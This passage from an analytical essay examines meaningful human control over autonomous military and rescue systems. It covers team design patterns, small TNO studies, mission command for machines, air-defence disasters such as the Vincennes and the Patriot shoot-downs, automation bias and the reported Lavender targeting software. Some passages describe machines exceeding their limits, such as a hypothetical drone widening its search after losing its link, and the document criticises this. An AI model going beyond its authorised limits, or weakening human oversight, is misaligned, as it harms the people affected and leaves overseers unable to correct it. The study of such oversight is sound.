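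The people who make these decisions also need enough time and information. For example, if a car suddenly hands control back to its driver in difficult traffic, the driver may take the blame for an accident they had no real chance to avoid. The scholar Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone".

The rule is hard to apply to the researchers' own naval examples, the torpedo, the mine and the armed vessel. It excludes "any autonomous machine behavior that influences the decision's outcome". A literal reading would rule out the mine, because its sound-matching software determines which ship it blows up, while a loose one would allow even the armed vessel, as long as somebody had written down a definition of "threat".

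If competent officers would disagree about what an order covers, a machine that follows it is making part of the decision. One way to test an order would be to ask several such officers what they would attack under it. They would all pick the same target for the torpedo. For the mine, they would probably agree on the type of ship, though some might ask whether a particular ship was carrying rescued sailors. If the order were to neutralise threats, they might well disagree about a fast boat that doesn't answer its radio.

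The definition of a moral decision is also very broad. A rescue robot that picks which room to search first affects who survives. If people had to make every such choice, the robot would save them little work. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest finding the critical decisions beforehand by working through scenarios with soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians. Such a group could decide that the robot may choose the order of rooms but not which of two injured people to help.

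### Six ways to divide a moral decision

The TNO researchers call the options "team design patterns", reusable descriptions of who does what and when tasks change hands. Several of their examples involve a drone that watches an area from low altitude. If civilians appear, someone has to choose between inspecting the area thoroughly and flying the drone higher to protect the civilians' privacy. The same drone can illustrate six patterns.

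| Pattern | What the team does | What has to hold | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint work | Software predicts what the drone would see at each altitude, and a person chooses | The person has time to weigh the advice and knows how reliable it is | The person follows all the advice, or ignores all of it |
| Monitoring with takeover | The drone flies itself until a supervisor notices civilians and takes over | The supervisor is paying attention, understands the situation and can act in time | The supervisor is busy, or notices too late |
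| Decision before the mission | A planner forbids low flight over civilians, and the drone follows the rule | The planner foresees the situation, and the drone can detect civilians | Events arise that the rule doesn't fit |
| Several people deciding beforehand | A commander sets the aim, a lawyer the privacy limits and a briefing officer the route | Each person knows what the others have decided | The instructions conflict, or everyone assumes that someone else has dealt with the civilians |
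| Advance decision plus a last check | The planner's rule applies, but an operator confirms or changes it when civilians appear | The link works, and the operator has newer information than the planner | The link fails, or the operator approves the plan without looking |
| Machine that recognises a moral problem | The drone detects civilians and asks a person to choose the altitude | The software recognises the problem, and someone is ready to decide | The software misses the problem, or alerts someone who knows nothing about the situation |

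Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that a pattern supports human control but doesn't guarantee it. The team or its headquarters still has to make sure a change of task doesn't surprise anyone. They add that researchers don't yet understand well what this requires in each context.

A takeover can fail even when the supervisor is attentive, as an invented example shows. Suppose the drone is flying at 15 metres per second when its camera picks up people in a courtyard 300 metres ahead. It will be above them in 20 seconds. The supervisor needs 5 seconds to turn from another task, 10 to work out who the people are and 3 to decide, and the drone needs 6 to climb. That adds up to 24 seconds, so the drone reaches the courtyard before it has finished climbing. Training might shorten the supervisor's part by a second or two, but having the drone slow down or climb while it waits would solve the problem.

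The drone's behaviour while it waits is a moral choice. Climbing protects the people's privacy, but the camera may lose sight of someone planting a bomb. Someone therefore has to choose this behaviour before the mission, as part of any good takeover plan.

Teams can decide in advance when a machine should lose some of its autonomy. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) recommends writing these conditions into the operation's plan, based on how far people trust the machine and how much is morally at stake. An unreliable drone near civilians would have to switch to a lower level of autonomy, while a dependable rover mapping an empty building could work alone. A dependable drone near civilians is a harder case because the team has a reason to let it work alone where a mistake would do the most harm.

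### What if the machine doesn't notice the moral problem?

Recognising a moral problem is easier for a machine than solving one. A drone that could decide for itself how high to fly over civilians would be an "artificial moral agent", and van Diggelen and colleagues write that the technology for this is still in its infancy. A drone that asks a person for help only has to detect the civilians. But if it fails to detect them, it will make a decision that a person should have made.

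Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, examine this problem in robots that search burning buildings. Such a robot might use the number of victims, the duration of the fire and the risk of collapse to predict whether a decision is morally sensitive. If so, it passes the decision to a firefighter. The firefighter also supervises the decisions that the robot keeps, with four possible results:

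- **Hit:** the firefighter takes over a moral decision that the robot failed to recognise.
- **Miss:** the firefighter leaves such a decision to the robot.
- **False alarm:** the firefighter takes over a decision that had no moral side.
- **Correct rejection:** the firefighter leaves an ordinary decision to the robot.

The dangerous errors are misses, in which the robot fails to recognise a moral decision and keeps it instead of passing it to the firefighter. A better robot may make misses harder for the firefighter to catch. Suppose a mission involves 200 decisions, of which 20 are moral. A mediocre robot recognises 10 of these and keeps the other 190 decisions, so the firefighter has to spot 10 moral decisions among 190, or 1 in 19. A good robot recognises 18, which leaves 2 among 182, or 1 in 91. The good robot makes far fewer mistakes, but the firefighter has to watch a long series of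 correct decisions to find one.

If engineers made the robot more cautious, it might recognise 19 of the 20 moral decisions but also hand over 36 ordinary ones, and the firefighter would then have to make 55 decisions instead of 18. The four results cover only the decisions that the robot keeps, so they leave out these needless handovers. A fair test should count them separately, because they take up time the firefighter needs for supervision. Verhagen and colleagues based their proposals on a focus group of five experts and still have to show that the method works with real teams.

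If no pattern would keep people in charge of the moral decisions, van Diggelen and colleagues favour restricting where the machine may be used, for example by banning armed ground robots from towns.

### Eight soldiers and a robot dog

For the Dutch defence ministry, the TNO researchers also explored what soldiers would want from robots on such a mission. The researchers invented a United Nations operation in a country called Maresland, where an explosion has hit a block of flats. One military team has to find and rescue victims. Another secretly gathers intelligence on possible attackers and tries to prevent a second explosion. Each team consists of three soldiers and five dog-shaped robots with cameras, heat sensors, microphones and speakers. The robots are unarmed because the ministry doesn't plan to arm them. They have the abilities that the researchers expected robots to have in about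 eight years.

Eight soldiers walked through the mission on a treadmill in virtual reality. The scenario included robots within sight and out of sight, a house search, sorting victims by urgency, and a lost network connection. A week later, they returned for a workshop on the values at stake.

Several soldiers said that control was important but shouldn't increase their workload, for instance by making them approve many of the robot's actions. They felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. They also found it hard to tell whether a robot in front of them was their own or the enemy's. In response, the researchers required the next design to let soldiers see where each robot is and what it is doing, with less communication. They also suggested that making more decisions before the mission could reduce the workload.

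In the workshop, the soldiers wanted robots to assist while people stayed responsible, and they considered human judgement essential for triaging victims. One soldier put care above speed in every case. The soldiers expected trust in the robots to grow slowly and disappear quickly. They also wanted training, and briefings before and after each mission.

The soldiers also noticed practical problems that a task diagram would not show. A robot's camera is about 70 centimetres above the ground, so it may miss a victim whom a standing soldier would see. The robot can't handcuff anyone if a search turns into an arrest. An enemy who spots it will also know that soldiers are close behind. Since missions seldom go to plan, the soldiers wanted robots to have instructions for likely deviations.

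The study helps identify what a design should provide, but it is weak evidence that any design works. It involved eight soldiers and had no comparison group. The researchers hadn't yet chosen a team design pattern, so the results can't show which one gives people more control. The soldiers also reported how much control they felt, which may differ from how much they had. Someone who can see a robot may feel in control of it but still fail to stop it in time.

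### What happens when researchers compare the patterns?

TNO researchers had already tried out three patterns in a hospital simulation. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), seven people with healthcare experience sorted patients during a pandemic, sending each one to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. The participants first worked alone, then with software that gave advice, then with software that divided the patients between itself and them, and finally as supervisors of software that made every decision.

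Participants felt responsible and in control when software advised them, but many changed their minds when its advice differed from their choice. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the advice came from the choices of ten people who weren't medical experts.

When the software divided the patients, people could focus on their own cases and overrule the division. Yet five participants found it hard to keep an overview. They felt they had to watch every case because the software could give a patient the last intensive-care bed, which changed what they could do for the next one. Two others relied on the software, which gave them more time. Dividing the decisions is therefore not enough if one decision uses up what another needs. The same would apply if a drone fired the last missile or revealed the team's position.

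The software's test for a moral problem was also very narrow. It passed patients to the participant only if two with the same score needed one bed. The score depended mainly on symptoms, but the software added or subtracted 0.25 for each of four characteristics (age, profession, gender and family situation), based on which groups the participant had said beforehand should have priority. If a participant had stated a preference on all four, a patient with average symptoms who matched them all would score 3 and qualify for intensive care, while a patient with severe symptoms who matched none would score 2 and go to the ward. Most people would call that a moral decision, but because the scores are not tied, the software would make it unless the participant stepped in.

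In the last round, participants couldn't overrule the software, and all of them disliked this arrangement. They didn't feel responsible for the software's decisions. It could explain its choices, but some participants had no time to read the explanations. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients," one said. Everyone did the rounds in the same order, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the differences between rounds. The study had seven participants, enough to suggest possible problems but too few to show how common they are.

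Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) developed the triage task into a measure of control with subjective, normative and moral components. Measuring these separately makes sense because people can feel in control of a team that is breaking the guidelines.

### Who should do the dividing?

More recent experiments have tested whether people or machines should assign the tasks. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), people and a robot put together tangram puzzles. When people could use voice commands, all of them understood that the commands affected who did what. When the robot assigned the tasks, only 31% correctly named the factors it used. Another 38% couldn't understand its reasons, and 30% hadn't paid attention to them. Only one participant preferred the robot's division of tasks, and that person assumed it was efficient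 without understanding it.

A soldier who doesn't know why a machine has kept a decision can't easily tell whether it should have handed that decision to a person. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) studied moral decisions in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*. They found that people preferred being more involved to giving the software more autonomy, and took on more moral responsibility when the software explained the possible consequences.

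Automatic allocation works better when it only has to choose which person helps a machine. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), operators solved Sudoku puzzles while robots occasionally failed and needed help. Compared with random assignment, an adaptive method cut the average length of a failure from 313 to 258 seconds. It also cut the difference in repair time between two operators from 132 to 34 seconds, without slowing their puzzle solving. This could help with the drone operator's queue of alerts. But random assignment is a weak baseline, and repairing a robot requires no judgement about whether to attack.

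Software that advises operators on what to do next may not reduce their workload. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), people who directed several search-and-rescue drones liked the advice. Their workload scores were slightly lower with it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The advice also created new tasks, which may have used up much of the time it saved.

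Sharing a task with a machine can also change how responsible people feel. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025) reports that people felt less responsible when they made moral decisions with either of two AI systems. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants' views of how responsible an overseer was depended on which actions a support system left available, but their views of the developer's responsibility didn't change significantly. Tossell and Kuenne (2025) found that robotic advisers can influence people's moral decisions and that this influence can affect later judgements. A machine may therefore have influenced the final choice that the TNO rule requires a person to make.

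### From control to command

Some military researchers think control is the wrong idea for machines that work by themselves. In *Meaningful Human Command*, which shares its main title with Devitt's paper, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose treating a machine more like a subordinate commander. Devitt wanted commanders to write directives for particular scenarios, but Hepworth and colleagues start from "mission command", a philosophy with roots in the Prussian army that NATO has adopted. Under mission command, a commander explains a mission's purpose, the required result and the limits, and subordinates work out how to achieve that result.

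They argue that control fails where armies most want autonomous machines, because an enemy can jam the link and waiting for approval slows the machine down. They also see command as a better basis for accountability than one operator's ability to press a stop button, because armies hold people responsible through the chain of command.

This disagreement is partly about definitions. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. TNO's definition is wider and includes decisions made before a mission. If a commander limits the area in which a drone may operate and then loses contact with it, TNO would say the commander had exercised prior control, while Hepworth and colleagues would call this command. The substantive disagreement is over how freely the machine may interpret its orders and whether it may go beyond its limits.

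In the main example, which is fictional, a soldier needs urgent surgery, but sending an aircraft is too dangerous. The commander assigns the rescue to an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers three routes. The commander chooses one partly hidden by trees, gives concealment priority over speed, and orders the vehicle to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time.

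The vehicle first slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends the commander a message, but it doesn't get through at first, so the vehicle takes the detour without approval. The commander receives the message partway through the detour and approves the decision. Hepworth and colleagues present this as good mission command, similar to what they would expect from a human team.

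The result seems sensible for an ambulance but would be alarming for a weapon. Suppose a drone is allowed to search one square kilometre. It finds nothing, loses its link and widens the search because its commander wanted the enemy's tanks destroyed. The commander can disapprove of an attack afterwards but can't undo it. Limits on area and time are supposed to make up for the lack of supervision, and they can't do that if the machine may relax them as soon as supervision ends. It would be safer if the drone had to stop or return when it lost its link.

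### Is a machine like a subordinate?

Mission command works among people because subordinates can understand what their commander wants. In 2020, Robert Bunker judged that shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative applied only partly to machines, and that mutual trust didn't apply. Hepworth and colleagues agree with him about trust but change the other four to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative. Their case rests largely on the fictional rescue, in which they decided how well the vehicle would perform. They also write that researchers have "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined" what a machine understands, which makes a plain "yes" hard to justify.

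In one example of how people could misjudge a machine, a supply vehicle keeps following a platoon's sergeant because a quirk in its software gives too much weight to familiar data. The soldiers start to treat it like a loyal dog. Their mistake is harmless here, but they could make the same one about a machine that seems to share their idea of a threat.

Armies check that human subordinates have understood their orders. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe two ways of doing this. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and their commander's intent. In a back brief, they explain in detail how they will carry out the mission, covering routes, timing, risks and resources. The commander can then correct misunderstandings before anyone moves.

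The vehicle in the rescue story also gives a back brief, but a fluent summary is weaker evidence that a machine has understood the order than that a soldier has. The soldier has had years of shared training and will probably apply the order as other soldiers would. Software might repeat the order perfectly and still treat a parked bus as a troop carrier. Commanders would learn more from tests that include situations the order doesn't cover than from a back brief.

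A human subordinate can also refuse an order. Soldiers have a duty not to carry out a clearly unlawful order, such as an order to kill prisoners, and a commander who gives one risks being disobeyed and creates witnesses. Refusal isn't among the principles of mission command that Hepworth and colleagues collect from Western armies, although they want legal and ethical guardrails. Engineers could program a machine to reject some orders, such as attacks on hospitals marked on its map, but it would still carry out an unlawful order if the reason it was unlawful wasn't in its data. Operators and technicians could refuse to launch the machine, but fewer people would need to go along with the attack than if soldiers carried it out.

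The analogy breaks down most clearly over responsibility. A court can punish a soldier who commits a war crime, and in some cases a commander who failed to prevent it. A machine can't commit a crime or be punished, so its commander would have to answer for the decision to use it and the limits set on it. Hepworth and colleagues say that accountability stays with people, but they also want to ensure it at the level of the whole military unit. Unit-level accountability could bring back the problem of many hands unless an army names the person who answers for each machine.

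### How armies limit delegated tasks

Mission command has always relied on more than trust. Madison and colleagues describe several other practices that they say give commanders acceptable, though not absolute, control. Orders and planning tables specify tasks, times and the people responsible. Shared displays and reports let headquarters follow a mission. Staffs rehearse in exercises, some against a live opponent who is free to improvise. Military lawyers review the rules of engagement, and commanders at every level must make sure their people follow them.

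These practices sometimes fail even when people do all the work. During the 2003 battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq, units relied on radio without face-to-face briefings, and an American A-10 aircraft attacked US Marines by mistake. In 2015, US forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Madison and colleagues blame poor intelligence and communication, and a failure to identify the target and follow the rules of engagement. Replacing a subordinate with a machine wouldn't remove these causes, since the machine would depend on the same intelligence and radio links.

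They expect AI to speed up command and reduce the number of staff it needs. People would still make critical decisions, but software might prepare plans and orders with little oversight. They argue that a smaller staff would make it easier to trace who was in control, but admit that human–machine teams would become much more complex. They also warn that people who only monitor AI may lose track of the situation and be unable to intervene effectively.

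Smaller staffs would also weaken the checks that now limit delegated tasks. Confirmation briefs and back briefs work because someone who didn't write the plan listens and asks questions. If software drafts an order and only one officer reads it, a misunderstanding that a larger staff might have caught could reach the machine that carries out the order.

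## When does human control exist on paper but fail in use?

An officer who approves a machine's proposal may be unable to notice that it is wrong. Air defence provides some of the best evidence, because militaries have automated it for decades and official inquiries have examined several disasters. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied five occasions when such systems shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They argue that automation has left operators with a very small but impossibly complex role. Operators mostly watch, and then have to judge within seconds or minutes whether the machine is right.

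Bode and Watts show how people with full authority to hold fire came to shoot down the wrong aircraft. Because they chose cases of failure, their study can't show how often operators prevent mistakes.

### Four minutes on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that connects radar, computers and weapons. Aegis tracked the airliner but couldn't identify the type of aircraft. The captain made the decision to fire, so he was what is usually called "in the loop".

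The airliner appeared on the Vincennes's radar at 10:47, and the captain decided to fire at 10:51. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had taken off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter joining the battle. The airliner was heading for the ship and didn't answer warnings on military and civilian channels. The crew also told the captain that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might, when it was climbing.

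This last mistake apparently began when Aegis changed the airliner's track number. Aegis first tracked the airliner as 4474, but the frigate USS Sides, which shared data with the Vincennes, was tracking it as 4131, and Aegis automatically switched to that number. The number 4474 then went to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. The captain didn't know about the change, and anyone who looked up the old number would have found an aircraft that really was descending. The airliner's entry showed the correct altitude, but the officer responsible for air defence didn't check it.

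The Pentagon's investigators found that Aegis had performed as designed and that combat stress had probably contributed significantly to the mistake. But it is a design weakness for a system to reassign a number in the middle of a battle without making sure the captain knows. After a seven-year research project, the navy changed the displays to remove obvious sources of error.

Several earlier decisions had made the mistake more likely. In May 1987, the captain of the frigate USS Stark chose not to attack an Iraqi jet, which then hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The United States responded by giving its captains more freedom to fire first. Aegis's long-range radar was supposed to give crews time to identify aircraft, but the ship lost much of that time by operating close to an airfield. No Aegis cruiser had been in combat before, and several senior crew members were reportedly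 uncomfortable with the computerised work.

The captain of the Sides looked at the same radar data and held his fire because the aircraft hadn't behaved like a combat aircraft. His specialists recognised its civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired. The Sides didn't have Aegis, but it doesn't seem to have been in the gunfight either, so the comparison can't show whether automation or danger explains the captains' different decisions.

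Crew at the tactical level had the last and simplest chance to prevent the attack, by reading the altitude on the display. Staff at the operational level could have helped much earlier by keeping the ship away from the airport's departure routes. They could also have taught crews that silence doesn't show whether an aircraft is hostile. Bode and Watts cite a study by Dirk Maclean which points out that an airliner may fail to answer a warning just as a hostile aircraft may.

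### The Patriot's missile that was a Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the aircraft had been wrongly identified as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. Such missiles home in on radars, so the Patriot crew believed they were the target. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. These were two of the 11 attacks (18%) that Patriots made during the operation.

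In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot crew decides on each launch. In automatic mode, the battery can fire by itself once the crew has set it to "ready", and the crew can only veto. Bode and Watts write that US forces used the automatic mode in both Gulf wars. But the British summary they quote describes a crew that launched the missile against the Tornado and had about one minute to decide. Puscas (2022) writes in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a UNIDIR report, that Patriot operators have ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The mode used in each attack is therefore uncertain, although a human seems to have decided to fire on the Tornado.

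The battery crew saw a symbol for a missile. They sent an electronic query to check whether it was a friendly aircraft and received no answer. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's equipment for answering had probably lost power, though it seemed normal to the pilot and navigator. The battery was also in "autonomous mode", which here seems to mean that it was working apart from other units because of its communications equipment, not that it chose when to fire. The battery crew had no second source of information, so they had little reason to doubt the symbol.

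The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules of engagement. According to paragraphs from the inquiry, reposted on an aviation forum under the title *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, the computer classified the Tornado as a missile because the aircraft matched the criteria for one as it began its descent. Those criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The investigators thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

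| Earlier decision | Who could have changed it | Effect on the crew |
|---|---|---|
| To use very broad criteria for missiles | Those who set and approved the software's criteria | A friendly aircraft on its way to land appeared as a missile |
| To put up with known faults in classification and in friend-or-foe equipment | Senior army and defence officials | The crew weren't told when to doubt the system |
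| To cut crews' training and experience after 1991 | Army leadership | A 22-year-old lieutenant fresh from training made the call |
| To operate the battery apart from other units | Operational commanders | The crew couldn't easily compare their screen with a wider picture |
| To allow self-defence on the strength of the classification | Those who wrote the rules of engagement | No rule stopped the crew from treating a friendly aircraft as a missile |

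A careful crew might therefore still have shot down the Tornado, whereas a careful crew on the Vincennes could have found the right altitude on the display. Officials at the strategic and operational levels were best placed to prevent the Patriot's mistakes, and they had ten days between the two attacks to tighten the rules. After the second attack, the army had to get authorisation from the air force before a Patriot could fire. Under such a rule, someone with a wider view of the air traffic would have had to approve the attack on the F/A-18.

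John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, wrote that the new rule "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission to fire. A more selective rule might require approval for attacks on aircraft but not on ballistic missiles. That rule wouldn't have saved an aircraft that the computer had labelled a missile, unless someone had also checked the label.

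The army's confidence in the Patriot rested partly on a doubtful record. According to official figures, it destroyed 79% of the Scud missiles launched at Saudi Arabia in 1991 and 40% of those launched at Israel. A congressional report put the true share below 9%.

Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a ballistic missile defence system uses lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley complained that forces could satisfy the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

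### Why people agree with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, using a simulated flight task. All the students in the study had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, they followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

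Professionals make these errors too, as Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found when they tested airline pilots in *Automation Bias* (1998). Telling pilots that they would be held accountable made no significant difference. But pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. An army that names an officer responsible for each attack may therefore make blame easier to assign without making the officer check more carefully.

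Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias on a war-related task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

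The experiment can't establish that a short course on AI is worse than none, though the result might suggest it. Participants already had their knowledge of AI when they arrived, and those who knew a lot may have differed in other ways. The participants were also ordinary adults who faced no danger. A trained crew may check more carefully, or may agree faster because a missile could be on its way.

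Agreeing with a machine can also be reasonable. Suppose a system raises 100 alerts, 95 of them correct, and an operator's own judgement is right 80% of the time.

| Policy | Wrongful attacks | Real threats left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Always agree with the machine | 5 | 0 |
| Always follow the operator's own judgement | 1 | 19 |

The operator who thinks independently makes 20 mistakes instead of 5, with 4 fewer wrongful attacks but 19 more real threats ignored. Independent thinking is still the better policy if one wrongful attack is more than 4.75 times as bad as ignoring one real threat. That may not be true for a ship under missile attack, but it often will be for an army choosing whether to bomb a house tonight or investigate until tomorrow. A commander who judges operators only by overall accuracy will teach them to agree with the machine in both cases.

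Several pressures push operators towards agreement even when they ought to check:

- Speed prevents them from looking for other evidence. Iran's Tor-M1, which shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, gave its operator about ten seconds to interpret the radar data.
- Workload does harm in both directions. An overloaded operator can't examine each alert, as with the eight drones and one supervisor, while an operator with nothing to do stops paying attention. The US Army's review of the Patriot attacks found this lack of vigilance to be one of the main causes.
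- Opaque outputs hide the reasons for a classification. A missile symbol doesn't reveal how narrowly the aircraft met the criteria.
- Poor displays make the relevant fact hard to find, or attach it to the wrong object.
- Institutions reward agreement. The Patriot's crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Some of these problems get worse as a system becomes more reliable. Puscas describes this "automation conundrum", in which supervisors become less aware of what is happening and less able to take over. For example, an operator whose system fails once a year gets almost no practice at noticing a failure.

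Too little trust is also dangerous. Puscas attributes the Vincennes disaster partly to overconfidence in Aegis, while others call it a case of under-trust because the crew ignored a correct altitude display. Both descriptions are partly right, since the crew also relied on a track number that had come to refer to a different aircraft. Telling them to trust the system either more or less would not have helped unless they knew which outputs to check.

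### When several systems interact

People can control each of several systems separately and still lose control of the combination. On 25 March 2003, between the two fatal Patriot attacks, a Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16. According to Bode and Watts, the aircraft's equipment warned the pilot that a radar was targeting him, and he fired at the battery and destroyed it. He controlled his own weapon, and his equipment had correctly detected a threat. But he couldn't tell the battery's software that it had the wrong target, and the battery's crew couldn't change the warning he received.

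The changed track number on the Vincennes was another failure of this kind. Two ships need to use the same number for each aircraft, or they may fire at it twice. Reconciling the numbers made sense for the network but misled people who still had the old number in mind. Testing either ship alone wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Operators can also receive an alarm over a network without the means to check it. Before the Tor-M1's crew shot down the Ukrainian airliner, Iran's air-defence network had repeatedly told them that cruise missiles were coming, according to an Iranian commander quoted by Bode and Watts. The crew had only a short-range radar and no full picture of civilian air traffic. They tried to ask for authorisation, but either jamming or heavy network traffic blocked the message. They then fired two missiles, and 176 people died.

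Testing can't cover every combination of the systems' modes. Ten systems with four modes each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations, not counting variations in the weather, the enemy's actions or the crews' mistakes. Commanders can reduce the number by restricting which systems may trigger one another. They can also require a person to confirm an alarm against a source independent of the system that raised it.

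### Target recommendations in Gaza

Control can weaken long before anyone launches a weapon if software helps draw up the list of targets. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* on software of that name that the Israeli military had allegedly used in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

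According to these sources, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. Yet the military knew that the software was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer said he had added nothing except a stamp of approval. Sources also described constant pressure to produce more targets.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom its forces may attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives.

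Outsiders can't settle this dispute without the military's records, because officers could have been ordered to examine every target independently and still have hardly examined any. Logs of how long officers spent on each name, what else they consulted and how many names they rejected would help.

If the sources are right, the lack of time was a choice. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, or roughly six weeks for 20 officers working eight hours a day with no days off. A headquarters can make time for longer reviews by hiring more analysts or approving fewer strikes, whereas the Patriot's crew couldn't slow down an incoming missile.

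The reported check would also miss most errors. If a 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would be wrongly marked. An officer who checks only that a target is male will notice if the system has marked a woman who uses a suspect's telephone, but not if it has marked the suspect's brother. The pilot who later releases the bomb is also unlikely to catch the error, just as the F-16 pilot above the clouds could not have corrected the planners.

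Human control can fail in use even when the weapon is not autonomous. When software supplies information about a target, whether people control the strike depends on how much any of them knows about the target from other sources.

### Do the machines change the people who use them?

Elke Schwarz thinks that better procedures can't fully solve such problems. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, she objects to the common assumption that technology is a neutral tool that people can use as they wish. She argues that people and digital systems form one network, in which the machines help shape what people notice, how they reason and which actions occur to them. In her view, an operator is part of this network rather than a controller outside it.

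Her example is ATLAS, a US Army programme to help ground vehicle crews find and attack targets three times as fast as they could manually. The software presents "objects of interest", and a person chooses among them and pulls the trigger. That person formally makes the decision, but the software has already selected the options, and the system's purpose is to speed up the decision.

Schwarz identifies three limits on people's ability to act as moral agents in such a system. The first is cognitive, because people start to reason in the system's categories. The second is epistemic, because with neural networks even the engineers who set the goal may be unable to follow how the software reaches it. The third is temporal, because people and machines work at very different speeds. She concludes that adding a person to the loop may not add the moral judgement they were supposed to provide.

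Schwarz's argument is a useful correction to Wood's comparison of weapons with thermostats, because a thermostat doesn't influence its owner's idea of who is dangerous. But it is less clear that this influence makes moral agency impossible, since maps, binoculars and intelligence files also direct people's attention, and soldiers can still judge what they see. The Patriot's crew faced all three limits in 2003, but much of the cause lay in ordinary problems that officials could have changed: broad criteria, short training and missing information. Schwarz's argument is strongest for systems bought for their speed, because giving people time to think would defeat that purpose.

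Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, examines what happens when many armies use such systems for decades. She distinguishes written norms, such as treaties and declarations, from unwritten ideas about what is appropriate. States say they support human control, but few specify how good it has to be, so their everyday practice sets the standard. If crews on ships around the world normally have a few seconds to veto an attack, people start to regard a few seconds as enough, although no government argued for that standard.

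Bode traces this through three technologies. At least 89 states have air-defence systems, and many of these systems have reduced operators to supervisors. Loitering weapons designed for use against people can stay airborne for 15 minutes to six hours, and many appear to have an unused capability to attack without approval. The Turkish company STM advertised its Kargu-2 drone as having an autonomous mode, but after a UN panel described the drone as a lethal autonomous weapon, the company insisted that an operator performs every mission. Decision-support software spreads human–machine interaction over many stages of targeting.

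The evidence shows convincingly that the practice exists, but it is weaker on whether states consider it acceptable. The US Army called the rate of Patriot attacks on friendly aircraft unacceptable, and both the army and the navy made changes after their disasters. Bode and Watts reply that these changes only adjusted tactics and displays, and that nobody seriously reconsidered whether to keep automating. That supports a narrower version of Bode's claim, in which militaries reject the bad results but tend to keep the division of work between humans and machines that helped to cause them.

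### Can interfaces, training and limits restore control?

Many engineers would answer that these failures show how to do better. Puscas says an interface should let an operator observe what the system is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it. It should also help with each stage of understanding a situation. On the Vincennes, these stages would have meant seeing that the aircraft was climbing, realising that it was probably an airliner and foreseeing that it would pass by.

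Designers can start from what operators need. In studies of reconnaissance drones, operators wanted to steer the camera and leave the flying to the software, so designers removed the controls for the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. To keep supervisors alert, an interface can prompt them to search for particular objects or investigate anomalies. A system can also signal when it is uncertain and needs their input. Studies have found that showing a system's uncertainty improves people's performance, including when they have to take over.

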